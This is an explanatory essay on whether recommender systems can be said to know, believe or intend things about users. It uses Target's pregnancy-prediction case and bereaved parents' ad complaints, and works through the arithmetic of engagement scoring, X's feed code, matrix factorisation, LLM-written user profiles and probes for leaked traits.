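# Whether Recommender Systems Know, Believe or Intend Anything About Their Users

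## What it means to say that a recommender knows its user

A recommender system is software that chooses and ranks items such as videos, posts, songs, news stories or goods for sale for a particular user. Most people use one several times a day, in a social media feed, a streaming service or an online shop. Many of them describe it in words normally used for people, saying that the feed "knows" them, the app "thinks" they are pregnant or the site "wants" them to keep scrolling. Whether anything inside the software justifies those words depends partly on how engineers build it and partly on what knowledge, belief and intention are, which philosophers still dispute.

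Suppose a woman who shops regularly at one online store is pregnant and has told nobody. One week the store's home page starts to show prams and unscented lotion near the top. Does the site know that she is pregnant?

The store logs what she searches for, opens, lingers over and buys. The software estimates how likely she is to click on or buy each product it could show her, and sorts the products by those estimates. Engineers call the logged actions engagement. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* puts engagement prediction at the core of social media feeds, and counts Amazon's product recommendations and Netflix's film recommendations as the same class of software. Companies use engagement because they can count clicks immediately, whereas nobody can measure how showing one item at one moment affects revenue or whether customers come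 back. Neidhardt (2026), in *Beyond Personalization*, a summer-school lecture in Vienna, gives rough figures for a large platform: a billion items in stock, a thousand candidates for a given user, a hundred that the software ranks closely and ten that the user sees.

The ranking score is typically a weighted sum of several estimates. Suppose the store uses

score = P(click) + 10 × P(purchase)

where P stands for an estimated probability. For an average customer a pram might get 0.01 + 10 × 0.001 = 0.02. For the woman in the example, after some weeks of purchases, it might get 0.12 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.32, and the pram climbs from far down the list to the top of the page. No term in the sum stands for pregnancy. Her estimates may have risen only because earlier customers with similar baskets went on to buy prams.

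### The Target case

The example has a real precedent, which Charles Duhigg (2012) reported in *How Companies Learn Your Secrets*, an article for the *New York Times Magazine*. In 2002 two marketers at Target, an American chain of general stores, asked a new statistician, Andrew Pole, whether he could work out that a customer was pregnant even if she did not want the company to know. New parents are valuable to a retailer because their shopping habits are changing, and Target hoped to reach them in the second trimester, before competitors could find them through public birth records. Pole began with the company's baby-shower registry, where women had volunteered their due dates, and looked at how their purchases changed as the date approached. They bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester, calcium, magnesium and zinc supplements some time in the first twenty weeks,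 and scent-free soap and extra-big bags of cotton balls near the end. Pole used about 25 products to give each shopper a "pregnancy prediction" score and an estimated due date. He ran the program on every regular female shopper in the national database and gave the marketers a list of tens of thousands of women who were probably pregnant.

Pole could see from the registry who was pregnant, which the imaginary store may be unable to do, so he could fit a model to pregnancy itself. Eric Siegel, who founded the trade conference where Pole presented the work in October 2010, found this the novel part. Marketing models normally predict purchases, not a condition that in turn predicts them.

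There is good evidence that the project existed. *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?* (Piatetsky, 2014) reprints a book excerpt in which Siegel recounts that a video of Pole's talk went online before any journalist took an interest. Other details are less certain. An unnamed Target employee gave Duhigg the invented example of Jenny Ward, an Atlanta shopper whose purchases of lotion, supplements, an oversized purse and a bright blue rug give her an 87 per cent chance of being pregnant. The figure illustrates what a score looks like and does not measure how often Target was right. Target replied that almost all of Duhigg's statements contained inaccurate information, but declined to identify the errors.

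Most people remember the part about the father. About a year after Pole built the model, a man walked into a Target outside Minneapolis with coupons for cribs and baby clothes that the company had sent to his daughter, who was still in high school. He accused the store of encouraging her to get pregnant. When the manager later telephoned to apologise again, the man said she was due in August and apologised himself. Duhigg heard this from one unnamed employee who took part in the conversation, and nothing in the article connects the mailer to a score for the daughter. *Forbes* then ran the story under a headline in which Target "figured out" the pregnancy before the father did. Within two weeks, Justia's legal column *Should Target Tell Your Loved Ones You Are Pregnant, Or Should You?* (2012) retold it as fact.

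Piatetsky thinks it very unlikely that the model exposed the girl, because Target deliberately mixed its baby advertisements with others, such as a lawn mower next to nappies, so a father should have noticed nothing odd. That argument works only if the mixing began before the mailer went out, and Duhigg doesn't say when it began. The AI Incident Database's *Target didn't figure out a teen girl was pregnant* (2020) raises a simpler objection. If Target had sent maternity coupons at random, some would have reached pregnant teenagers whose fathers didn't know, and one of those fathers might have complained. Even if the model correctly identified the girl's pregnancy, one correct prediction wouldn't show how good the model was. Judging that requires its precision (the share of flagged women who were pregnant) and its recall (the share of pregnant women it flagged), and Duhigg's article gives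 neither.

Accounts also differ on why Target mixed the advertisements. An executive told Duhigg that some women reacted badly when the company's interest in their pregnancy was obvious. The statistician Kaiser Fung, whom Piatetsky quotes, suggested that the company expected many of the recipients not to be pregnant. Both explanations may be true, but to the extent that Fung is right, the people who ran the model did not treat its output as knowledge.

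In the BBC's *Facebook to stop targeting ads at UK woman after legal fight*, Tanya O'Carroll, a Londoner who works in technology policy, says that her Facebook advertisements filled with babies and motherhood within weeks of her finding out that she was pregnant in 2017. She describes the company as having "already determined" her pregnancy before she had told people in her private life. Her account is better evidence than the earlier Minneapolis story because it comes from a named witness, but it covers only what appeared on her screen. She could not see which of her actions had changed the advertisements, or whether any variable at Facebook stood for pregnancy.

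### Three ways to take "it knows"

Someone who says that the store knows a customer is pregnant may mean literally that the store, or something in it, has the same kind of mental state that her midwife will have after the first appointment. *Reclaiming Control* (2022), a paper in the journal *Social Epistemology*, gives reasons to doubt this. The paper is about mindreading, the capacity to attribute mental states to someone in order to predict, explain or influence what they do. On the usual view, a mindreader needs a mind and some understanding that a person's beliefs can be false. Software that personalises websites arguably has no mind and, the paper grants, clearly has no such understanding. The ordinary method behind "you might also like" predicts one kind of online behaviour from another, without sorting people by their psychology. Human observers add the talk of interests and wishes.

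"It knows" may also be shorthand for "it predicts well". The claim is then about error rates, and anyone with the figures can check it. On this reading, the claim could be true of a recommender with no mental life, and the famous claim about Target is unproven because the figures are missing.

People draw conclusions from the shorthand that only the literal claim would support. Shanahan (2022) similarly warned in *Talking About Large Language Models* that loaded words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" encourage people to see chatbots as more human-like than they are. A painful example for recommenders is the open letter that Gillian Brockell, a video editor at the *Washington Post*, wrote to technology companies in 2018 after her son was stillborn. "I know you knew I was pregnant," she wrote, in the text reproduced in CBS News' *Woman writes heartbreaking note to tech companies*. She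 had used pregnancy hashtags, and advertisements had followed. They continued after she searched for "baby not moving". She reasoned that if the companies were smart enough to realise that she was pregnant, they were surely smart enough to realise that her baby had died. That would be a fair expectation of a person who knew about the pregnancy, but a good prediction that someone will click on maternity wear does not justify it.

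The last possibility is that the speaker is knowingly engaging in make-believe. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, defends an account of this kind for conversation with machines. He borrows from the philosopher Kendall Walton the idea that make-believe can convey facts about a real object. Someone who hears "Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot" learns where the town is by imagining Italy as a boot, without believing that it is one. In the same way, a user who says "my feed has decided I'm a plumber" tells her friends quickly and accurately what her recommendations look like this week. Mallory's theory concerns the text that chatbots produce, and most recommenders produce none, but the map example does not depend on such text, so the account seems to carry over. Make-believe differs from shorthand because the user can extend it by adding that the feed is sulking, or that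 she must win it round, and these additions do not correspond to any error rate.

### What "it" refers to

The word "it" is as loose as "knows", and may refer to the trained model (the set of learned numbers that turns a customer's history into estimates), to the whole technical system, which also includes the logs, databases, filters and the page itself, or to the company. Duhigg moves between all of these. Most of his article attributes the knowledge to Target. Near the end, when he buys pacifiers in a strange city to see what happens, he writes that it is clear "to Target's computers" that he is on a business trip, and then that "Pole's prediction calculator took one look at me". Thirteen years later, the BBC's *The women taking Meta to task after their baby loss* described "algorithms" picking up a pregnancy, quoted a bereaved mother as saying that "technology" does not understand loss,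 and reported the response of Meta, the owner of Facebook, about "our systems".

Whether a recommender knows its user depends on what we count as the recommender. Once Pole had handed over his list, a marketer at Target could read a woman's name on it and believe, in the ordinary sense, that she was pregnant. At the online store, perhaps no employee ever looks at the customer's record, in which case only the software could have a belief about her. A similar question has come up about chatbots. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that the thing a person talks to is best understood as a virtual entity that belongs to one thread of conversation and its memory, rather than as the abstract model or the hardware. The counterpart for a recommender might be one customer's record together with the software that uses it.

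### Belief, knowledge, intention and awareness

Belief, knowledge, intention and awareness each need a working definition. A belief is a state that represents the world as being a certain way and disposes whoever has it to act accingly. Goldstein and Levinstein use the same two criteria when they ask whether language models have beliefs. Knowledge also requires the belief to be true, and not just by luck. An intention is a settled aim that guides what its holder does, so that the result comes about because the holder was trying to produce it. Awareness can mean that information is available across a system for reasoning, report and the control of action, or that there is something it is like to be the system, and philosophers distinguish the two.

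Having one of these does not guarantee having the others. A till receipt for lotion, zinc and cotton balls carries information about a pregnancy, because a trained person could infer it from the purchases, but no one supposes that the receipt believes anything. Coupons that reach a pregnant woman through a random mailing match the facts only by luck, and a sender who believed she was pregnant on no better basis would have a true belief without knowledge. In Brockell's case, whatever state drove the maternity advertisements no longer matched the facts after the stillbirth, which shows that knowledge can lapse while a record stays the same. A neighbour who notices the lotion in the woman's shopping bag may believe, and even know, that she is pregnant without intending anything about her. A person in dreamless sleep still believes that she has a job and intends to go to it in the morning, but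 experiences neither the belief nor the intention. So the store might carry information about the pregnancy without believing anything, or believe that the woman is pregnant without intending anything. It might conceivably have both beliefs and intentions without experiencing them.

### What depends on the answer

Whether a recommender knows its user may matter less for privacy than one would expect. If a colleague glances at the woman's screen and sees a row of prams, her secret is out, whatever the store believes. O'Carroll's lawsuit did not depend on a theory of mind either. Meta argued that its advertising was not direct marketing to individuals because advertisers could only target groups of at least 100 people, but the British data regulator disagreed. *Meta agrees not to process tech expert's data for direct marketing purposes* (Brick Court Chambers, 2025) summarises the settlement,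 in which the company agreed not to process O'Carroll's data for direct marketing or to profile her for that purpose. Still, many people would feel a difference between a number that nobody reads and an employee with a list of names, so it matters who or what is said to know.

It matters more for blame. One of the women in the BBC report, Hayley Dawe, marked pregnancy advertisements as spam after losing twins, but was still seeing such advertisements three weeks later. Arturo Bejar, a former senior manager at Meta, told the BBC that the button "was not connected to anything". On his account, the fault lay with people at the company, who left the button that way and can answer for it, rather than with a machine that failed to understand. Meta replied that its systems are not perfect and that it continues to refine them.

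Users also act on what they think the software is doing. In *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?*, Ghori, Dehpanah and colleagues (2021) interviewed forty people and found that they changed what they clicked and viewed to get the recommendations they wanted. Users can also draw conclusions about themselves. MPR News' *What companies know about your shopping habits* (2012) quotes Duhigg as saying that companies are better than consumers at "knowing what consumers are actually craving". A woman who believes this and sees prams on her home page before taking a pregnancy test has reason to treat them as evidence that she is pregnant. If she instead thinks the ranking reflects a correlation with an unpublished error rate, she has reason to buy a test and disregard the prams until she has the result.

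The remaining issue is moral status, or whether the software itself has claims on people. A system that could suffer or have experiences might have interests that its owners ought to respect. Accurate predictions about prams are no evidence of such interests, and even if the store's system had a belief about the customer, that would not be enough to establish them.

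## How a recommender builds and updates its record of a user

The pregnant customer's user record is everything the online store has stored about her. It contains a log of her actions and, usually, a user embedding, which is a list of learned numbers that summarises the log for prediction. Some companies also add labels or sentences about her. Whether any of this could count as knowing something about her depends on how the store creates it and how a new purchase changes it.

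### From a click to a ranked page

Few companies publish how their ranking works, but the social network X (2026), formerly Twitter, has released code for its "For You" feed with a description of each step. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) dates the announcement of this version to 20 January 2026. A shop could apply much the same steps to products instead of posts.

When a user opens the feed, the software fetches her recent actions and the list of accounts she follows. Scoring every post on the network would take too long, so it first gathers a shortlist. Some are recent posts from accounts she follows. For the rest, one neural network turns her history into an embedding, another turns each post into an embedding of the same length, and the software picks the posts whose embeddings best match hers. It then drops duplicates, old posts, posts from people she has blocked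 and posts she has already seen.

For each remaining post, a larger network uses her history to estimate 15 probabilities, including the chances that she will like, reply to, share or report the post, or follow or block its author. The software combines these into a score with a weighted sum, as the store did with clicks and purchases. The probabilities of a block, mute or report have negative weights, so they lower the post's score. The software then lowers the scores of posts from authors who appear repeatedly, sorts the posts and shows those at the top. Her reactions go into the log, so the next request starts from a slightly different history.

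Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced one post through the company's previous release, from 2025. That version gathered about 1,700 candidate posts per request and discarded any that were more than 48 hours old. With the default settings, it multiplied the score by 0.75 because the post was a reply and by 0.75 again because the viewer did not follow its author. Both reductions applied regardless of the viewer's tastes, and together they left 0.5625 of the original score.

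The weights matter just as much. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, report that the 2023 version of the feed gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5, and that the weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0. Suppose that for one user a post about getting babies to sleep has estimated probabilities of 0.02 for a reply, 0.01 for a retweet and 0.10 for a like, while a cat video has 0.005, 0.05 and 0.30. Under the 2023 weights the scores are

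baby post: 13.5 × 0.02 + 1.0 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.33

cat video: 13.5 × 0.005 + 1.0 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.27

and the baby post comes first. If the reply weight falls to 5.0 and the others stay the same, the scores become 0.16 and 0.23, and the cat video comes first. No estimate about the user has changed. Li and Gao call the estimates a forecasting task and the weights a judgement made by the platform. A user who sees fewer baby posts this week therefore can't conclude that the feed has "decided" she is no longer interested in babies, because someone at the company may have changed a weight.

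Published code has limits as evidence. In the 2025 release, Bekavac and Mayer found 30 ranking weights that all defaulted to zero because X had withheld the real values, and they note that outsiders can't confirm that the published code is the code that runs. The company's description also needs careful reading, because its engineers write that the network works by "understanding your engagement history" but then describe a network that takes in a sequence of actions and outputs 15 probabilities.

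### Matrix factorisation

*User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon, defines a user embedding as the output of a function that takes any number of a user's interactions and returns a fixed-length list of numbers. One simple way to do this is to average the embeddings of the items the user has interacted with. If the lotion has the embedding (0.2, 0.6) and the zinc tablets have (0.4, 0.8), a customer who bought both gets (0.3, 0.7).

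Matrix factorisation, a standard older method, learns the numbers for users and items together. It starts from a table with a row for every customer, a column for every product and a mark wherever a customer has bought or rated a product. Nearly all the cells are empty. The Amazon Fashion data used in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter, 2026) covers 1.1 million customers and about 199,000 products, and only 0.0042 per cent of the cells have marks. The method gives each customer and each product a short list of numbers, then adjusts the numbers to make the customer's list and the product's list match well where there is a mark.

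Alfasi and colleagues used 20 numbers per list, a length they chose arbitrarily. Two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the customer be (0.8, −0.2), a first item (0.9, 0.1) and a second item (−0.3, 0.7). To score an item, the software multiplies the first numbers together, multiplies the second numbers together and adds the results, an operation known as the dot product:

item one: 0.8 × 0.9 + (−0.2) × 0.1 = 0.70

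item two: 0.8 × (−0.3) + (−0.2) × 0.7 = −0.38

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. Here it gives about 0.67 for item one and 0.41 for item two, so item one ranks higher.

Training starts from random numbers and corrects them a little at a time. Suppose the customer buys item two. The right answer was 1 and the estimate was 0.41, so the error is 0.59. The program adds to the customer's numbers a fraction of the error times the item's numbers, and does the same to the item's numbers using the customer's old ones. If the fraction is one half, the customer moves from (0.8, −0.2) to about (0.71, 0.01) and item two moves from (−0.3, 0.7) to about (−0.06, 0.64). The estimate for item two rises from 0.41 to 0.49. (Real training uses much smaller steps and adds a penalty that keeps the numbers from growing too large.)

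The same purchase also lowers the estimate for item one from 0.67 to 0.65, although the customer did nothing to that item. It changes item two's numbers too, and therefore every other customer's estimate for item two. A customer's record in such a system is hard to separate from everybody else's, because her numbers only have meaning in combination with item numbers that other people's purchases have shaped.

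Training also needs examples of products people did not buy, or the model could succeed by giving every pair a high score. Engineers supply these by picking products at random from the empty cells and training the model to score them near 0. An empty cell may only mean that the customer never saw the product, but this procedure treats it as a rejection. The 0.67 is also not a purchase rate, because it depends partly on how many empty cells the engineers chose to sample. The score is useful for ranking products, but someone has to check it against real purchases before reading it as a probability.

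The record can also leave out whether a user liked an item. Amazon customers rate products from one to five stars, but Alfasi and colleagues counted any rating as a positive interaction, which they describe as standard practice for data this sparse. A one-star rating of a maternity dress would therefore be recorded the same way as a five-star rating.

Nobody assigns a meaning to the first or second number, and the training goal doesn't determine one. Replacing each pair (x, y) above with (−y, x) rotates the whole map by a quarter turn. The customer becomes (0.2, 0.8), item one (−0.1, 0.9) and item two (−0.7, −0.3). The scores are still 0.70 and −0.38, and every other prediction is also unchanged, but the number that came first now comes second. Two training runs on the same data could end in either arrangement, or in any other rotation, so there is no reason to expect one particular coordinate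 to stand for "baby products". Information about pregnancy may still be spread across several numbers, and researchers have methods for finding such patterns after training.

### Models that read the log in order

Matrix factorisation ignores the order of purchases. Someone who bought a cot, then nappies, then a toddler's bicycle probably needs something different from someone who bought the bicycle first and the cot last week. Sequence models use this order to predict the next item. *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues, 2025) compares the task to language modelling, in which a model predicts the next word.

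Two designs, SASRec and BERT4Rec, come up often in this literature. Wang-Cheng Kang and Julian McAuley published SASRec in 2018. If a customer bought lotion, zinc and cotton balls in that order, the model learns to predict zinc from lotion, and then cotton balls from lotion and zinc. BERT4Rec, which researchers at Alibaba published in 2019, learns to predict hidden items from those on either side, such as the zinc from the lotion and the cotton balls. To make a recommendation, the software adds a blank to the end of the list for the model to fill. Both models are transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and both weigh earlier items differently depending on which other items surround them.

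These models need no language, so their resemblance to language models can mislead. Klenitskiy and colleagues trained theirs only on records of which users interacted with which items, without titles or descriptions. Their model received each film as an arbitrary number that tended to occur near other such numbers. On a public set of film ratings, a small network similar in design to SASRec placed the film a user rated next among its top ten suggestions 17.4 per cent of the time.

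Sequence models also update differently. In the worked example, a training step changed the customer's stored numbers. In a sequence model, the new purchase is added to the end of the input, and the network computes a different embedding at the next request while its learned weights stay the same. When a user says that the feed has "learned" she is pregnant, the model's weights may have changed, or only its input may have, and she can't tell which from the feed.

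Some newer models produce the recommended item directly instead of scoring a shortlist. Engineers first give each item a semantic ID, a short series of codes derived from its content, so that two similar prams share most of their codes. In *HASTE* (2026) the series has four codes, and a language model generates them one after another from the user's history x. The probability of a whole item is the product of the steps:

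P(item | x) = P(code 1 | x) × P(code 2 | x, code 1) × P(code 3 | x, codes 1–2) × P(code 4 | x, codes 1–3)

If the four steps have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2, the pram's probability is their product, 0.02. The early codes might narrow the choice to baby goods, and the later ones to a particular pram. The method still has no separate entry for whether the customer is pregnant.

### What the large platforms are building

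According to *IDs That Mean Something* (2026), Google, Meta and the Chinese video company Kuaishou have all deployed semantic IDs, though as extra inputs to ordinary ranking models. On Meta's earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said that the company was merging language models with the recommenders behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads (quoted in Bekavac and Mayer).

Phrases like "Grok-based" can refer to several different designs. X uses the term for its 2026 ranking network, which its engineers built by adapting the code of Grok-1, a language model from X's sister company xAI. They borrowed the architecture, but they feed the network a history of actions and train it to output action probabilities. In the 2025 release, Grok was used to annotate posts. When an administrator switched the feature on, it attached 13 annotations to each post, including whether the post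 was spam or violent. These annotations describe posts and do not change the user record.

A language model changes the user record only when it writes about the user. Google and Spotify have both published accounts of systems that do this, discussed below under system C.

### "Belief" as a probability distribution

Engineers often use "belief" in a narrower sense than the ordinary one defined earlier. In robotics and planning, it means a probability distribution over something a system cannot observe directly. A robot's belief about its position in a corridor might be 0.7 that it is at the first door and 0.3 that it is at the second. A program updates these numbers by the rules of probability as new sensor readings arrive.

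A recommender can keep a belief of this kind about how likely a customer is to click on baby products. Call the unknown click rate θ. Before the store has any evidence about her, it might start from the Beta(1, 9) distribution, a curve over all values of θ between 0 and 1. The average of a Beta(a, b) curve is a/(a + b), so here it is 1/10, or 0.10. The store then shows her ten baby products and she clicks on four. The update adds the clicks to the first number and the showings without a click to the second:

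Beta(1 + 4, 9 + 6) = Beta(5, 15), with an average of 5/20 = 0.25

This follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the starting curve by the probability of the evidence. The starting curve is proportional to (1 − θ)^8. The probability of four clicks and six misses is proportional to θ^4 × (1 − θ)^6. Their product is θ^4 × (1 − θ)^14, which is the Beta(5, 15) curve.

The curve also shows how much evidence is behind the average, which a single estimate of 0.25 would not. Beta(5, 15) and Beta(50, 150) both have an average of 0.25, but the second reflects far more evidence. If the customer now ignores ten baby products in a row, Beta(5, 15) becomes Beta(5, 25) and its average falls to 0.17, whereas Beta(50, 150) becomes Beta(50, 160) and its average stays at about 0.24.

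The arithmetic assumes that θ is fixed and that every showing is equally informative, so clicks from last spring count as much as clicks from yesterday. These assumptions often fail. After a miscarriage, a customer with a long record of clicks on baby clothes would have to ignore a large number of showings before her average came down. Engineers can speed this up by giving older evidence less weight, but then they must choose how quickly that weight should decline.

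The distribution is about a click rate, θ, which can be high because a customer is pregnant, because her sister is, or because she designs baby clothes. To have a belief about pregnancy in the engineers' sense, the store needs a variable for pregnancy and figures that connect it with purchases. Suppose that 2 per cent of customers are pregnant, and that 30 per cent of these buy unscented lotion in a given month, against 5 per cent of everyone else. Out of 10,000 customers, 60 pregnant women and 490 other people buy the lotion, so a customer who buys it has a probability of 60/550, or about 0.11, of being pregnant. These figures are invented. A store would need real ones from people whose condition is known, such as those in Target's baby-shower registry.

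In the loosest engineering sense, even a single estimated click probability is a belief, because it gives a probability distribution over two outcomes, click and no click. Engineers' use of the word does not settle whether such estimates are also beliefs in the ordinary sense.

### Three reference systems

The designs above record different information about a person, so they raise different questions about whether a recommender knows, believes or intends anything about that person. Later sections use three simplified versions of the online store to make these differences easier to follow.

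| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores besides the log | Learned numbers, such as (0.71, 0.01, …) | Explicit labels or probabilities, such as "expecting a baby: 0.11" | A profile in sentences, such as "Has started buying unscented lotion and zinc; may be expecting a baby" |
| Who or what fixed the meaning | Nobody | The people who defined the label | The ordinary meaning of the words |
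| Effect of a new purchase | The numbers shift | The probability changes, or the label switches on or off | A language model rewrites the profile |
| How the ranking uses it | It combines the numbers with each item's numbers | It takes the label as one of its inputs | A language model reads the profile next to the candidate items |

System A covers matrix factorisation and models like SASRec. It may recommend good prams to the pregnant customer even though nobody created a field for recording pregnancy.

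Target's pregnancy score belongs in system B. So does the general approach that Kozaczuk and colleagues contrast with their own, in which a company chooses a list of user types beforehand and classifies every customer by it. If the list contains "new parent" but nothing for bereaved parents, the system cannot record that a customer is a bereaved parent, however strong the evidence in her log.

Real companies mix these designs, and some cases are hard to place. X has sorted about 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities, and Bekavac and Mayer found no statement in the release of what the members of any community have in common. A community number resembles a label, but it works more like the learned numbers of system A because nobody has given it a meaning. Grok also annotates posts with a political inclination, such as left, right or neutral. Code in the release can count how many posts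 of each kind a viewer received and log the totals with her user ID, although this logging is off by default. According to a comment in the code, the label does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release to contradict this. A table of these totals would be an explicit record about a user, as in system B, but it would not influence what she sees.

### Profiles in sentences

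The recommenders that *SteerEval* (2026) covers have two parts, one that writes a profile of the user in ordinary language and one that uses the profile to rank items. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version built at Google for a video platform with billions of users. The software groups the videos a person has watched by similarity and puts a few titles from each group into a prompt. A language model then names the interest behind each group, gives its reasons and suggests three related interests that might be new to the person. The model produced "bengali tv shows" from an ungrouped list of titles, but named the particular series when the titles were grouped.

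When Wang and colleagues asked thousands of American users about a label and three of the videos behind it, more than 80 per cent said that the label summarised the videos very or extremely closely. This result measures how well the label fitted a few videos, not how well it described the user. Users complained that some profiles omitted main interests, some included outdated ones and some treated occasional viewing as an interest. That last error could lead a recommender to write a sentence about a customer's own plans after the customer bought one present for a friend's baby.

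In a live test of more than 30 days, the profiles raised watch time by 0.04 per cent compared with the existing system. The effect was small but statistically significant, and the existing system was already highly tuned. For each request, the software picked two of the written interests at random, a conventional model searched for videos related to them, and the usual ranking determined whether those videos appeared. In the Google system, therefore, a language model writes the profile but does not read it, which is only half of what system C does.

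*Textual User Taste* (Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that Spotify has deployed to millions of listeners. A language model turns summaries of someone's listening into a profile with separate fields for music, podcasts, audiobooks and listening habits. The listener can add a note such as "more jazz". The software keeps this note separate from the observed behaviour so that the model can distinguish stated preferences from inferred ones.

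One of the Spotify experiments used a setup close to the whole of system C. A language model ranked five tracks, one of which the listener had gone on to play. The score was mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right track always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The model scored 0.656 without a profile, 0.776 with the listener's own written profile, and 0.477 with a stranger's, barely above the 0.46 expected from shuffling the tracks. So the listener's profile contained something specific to that listener, and the model relied on profiles enough that the wrong one lowered its score.

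The learned numbers still predicted listening better than the written profile. In a larger test of future listening, an ordinary embedding scored 0.956, while the written profile, converted into numbers for the same ranking model, scored 0.937. Combining the two raised the score to 0.962, but improved predictions over the ordinary embedding alone for only about 30 per cent of users. This goes against the intuition that a system must have a better grasp of someone if it has a readable description of her rather than a list of numbers.

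People can inspect written profiles. As *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) explains, a user can delete a preference that the system has wrongly inferred, which nobody can do with an embedding. But a readable profile doesn't guarantee that the ranking will follow it. In the Spotify tests, requests like "more jazz" raised the share of fitting tracks in the top twenty from 56 to 74 per cent, while "no electronic music" brought in more electronic music. The software had converted the sentence into an embedding, which captured the topic but lost the "no". Fazelnia and colleagues conclude that negative requests need explicit reasoning or a filter. In system C, as defined here, a language model reads the sentences themselves, which may avoid this failure.

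The sample profile in the table also goes further than anything these companies describe. Spotify prompts its model to avoid sensitive inferences and runs further checks for statements about protected characteristics. Google filters sensitive videos out of the data used to train its profile-writing model and screens the finished text. A real profile of the pregnant customer might mention only lotion and supplements.

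### Mind Modeling

The profiles at Google and Spotify describe tastes and habits. *Mind Modeling* (Gena, 2026) proposes that software should also keep explicit hypotheses about what a user believes, wants, intends, feels and knows. Each hypothesis has a confidence value between 0 and 1, which the software revises as the interaction continues. Likes and purchases remain in the record, but only as evidence for or against the hypotheses.

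Gena gives the example of a robot that helps an elderly person with daily medication. During a routine check-in, the person hesitates and doesn't mention the medicine. A conventional user model might record this as poor adherence. Gena's robot would keep three explanations open: the person believes they have already taken the medicine, they are unsure or have forgotten, or they are avoiding the subject. It would then ask a tactful question and use the answer to adjust its confidence in each explanation. In her notation, the next model of the user is m(t+1) = U(m(t), E(t), s(t)), where m(t) is the current set of hypotheses, E(t) the new evidence, s(t) the robot's own internal state and U the rule for updating. The robot uses a second rule to choose its action based on the hypotheses, its own state and the context.

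Gena distinguishes this from "belief tracking" as engineers usually practise it. She argues that ordinary probabilistic models contain hidden variables because these improve a prediction, and that the variables often last for a single task. The hypotheses she proposes are meant to explain behaviour and to persist from one conversation to the next. Suppose a customer in the online store opens a page of prams three times and closes it within seconds. System A would estimate a low chance of her buying. A Mind Modeling system would list possible reasons, such as that she might want a pram but think the prices too high, might be looking on behalf of a friend, or might find the page painful.

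The planned software combines language models with formal lists of mental states, so it belongs with system C, although its confidence values also resemble system B's probabilities. Gena says the paper offers no empirical validation. She also warns that such systems could over-interpret people and place too much confidence in what they infer. The store would face that problem immediately, because three short visits to a page fit all three explanations. A robot can ask about the medicine and get an answer, but unless the store asks the customer, it has little evidence for choosing between the explanations.

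## What can be read from a user's record and whether the ranking uses it

System A, the version of the online store that keeps only learned numbers, has no field for pregnancy, but its numbers may still carry information about it, as a till receipt can. Researchers look for such information with probes and sparse autoencoders. Finding it does not show that the ranking depends on it. To test that, researchers have to remove or change the information and see whether the recommendations change.

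### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that someone trains on the internal numbers of an existing system. Suppose the store has a baby registry and can tell from it which of 5,000 customers are pregnant. An analyst takes their embeddings, leaves the recommender itself untouched, and fits a formula such as

P(pregnant) = sigmoid(w₁ × first number + w₂ × second number + b)

The training program adjusts w₁, w₂ and b until the estimates are high for the pregnant customers and low for the others. The analyst then tests the formula on customers left out of the fitting. If it predicts pregnancy better than guessing, the embeddings carry information about pregnancy. The analyst named the trait by choosing the labels beforehand.

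A probe can be only modestly more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations* (Resheff, Elazar and colleagues, 2018) reports results from probing a recommender trained on MovieLens, a public set of film ratings from 6,040 people. The probe for gender was right 77.8 per cent of the time, but always answering "male" would have been right 71.7 per cent of the time, because that was the share of men in the data. The probe for age, in seven brackets, was right 44.9 per cent of the time, compared with 34.7 per cent for always naming the largest bracket.

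Balanced accuracy avoids the problem by averaging the share of women and the share of men that the probe classifies correctly, so always answering "male" scores 0.5. *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training* (Ganhör, Penz and colleagues, 2022) used this measure on the same film data with a different recommender, which compresses a person's viewing history into a short vector and reconstructs the history from it. The probe scored 0.707 on films and 0.717 on a set of music listening records. Its plain accuracy on films was 0.692, lower than always answering "male" would score. Together, the two film scores imply that the probe correctly classified about 74 per cent of the women and 67 per cent of the men. Because men were the large majority, fewer than half of the people it labelled as women would have been women.

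Resheff and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect results like these. Let v be whether a customer buys a product, v̂ the system's prediction and d a trait such as pregnancy. Write H(v | d) for the uncertainty about the purchase that remains once the trait is known, and I(a; b) for the uncertainty about one thing that the other removes. Their theorem is

if I(v; v̂) > H(v | d), then I(v̂; d) > 0

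Suppose that the uncertainty about a purchase is 1 bit (the uncertainty of a fair coin toss) and that knowing whether the user is pregnant removes 0.3 bits. If a system's predictions remove 0.8 bits, they must contain some information about pregnancy. If the two were statistically independent, together they would remove at least 1.1 bits, which is more than the total uncertainty. The user embedding must contain at least as much information about pregnancy as the predictions do, since the system computes the predictions from it.

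The theorem does not fully support the paper's conclusion that any meaningful recommender leaks any characteristic of its users. A trait that removed only 0.02 bits of uncertainty about purchases would be certain to leak only if the predictions removed more than 0.98 bits, and real recommenders are far less accurate than that. For traits that only weakly influence purchases, someone has to run the probe to find out whether they leak.

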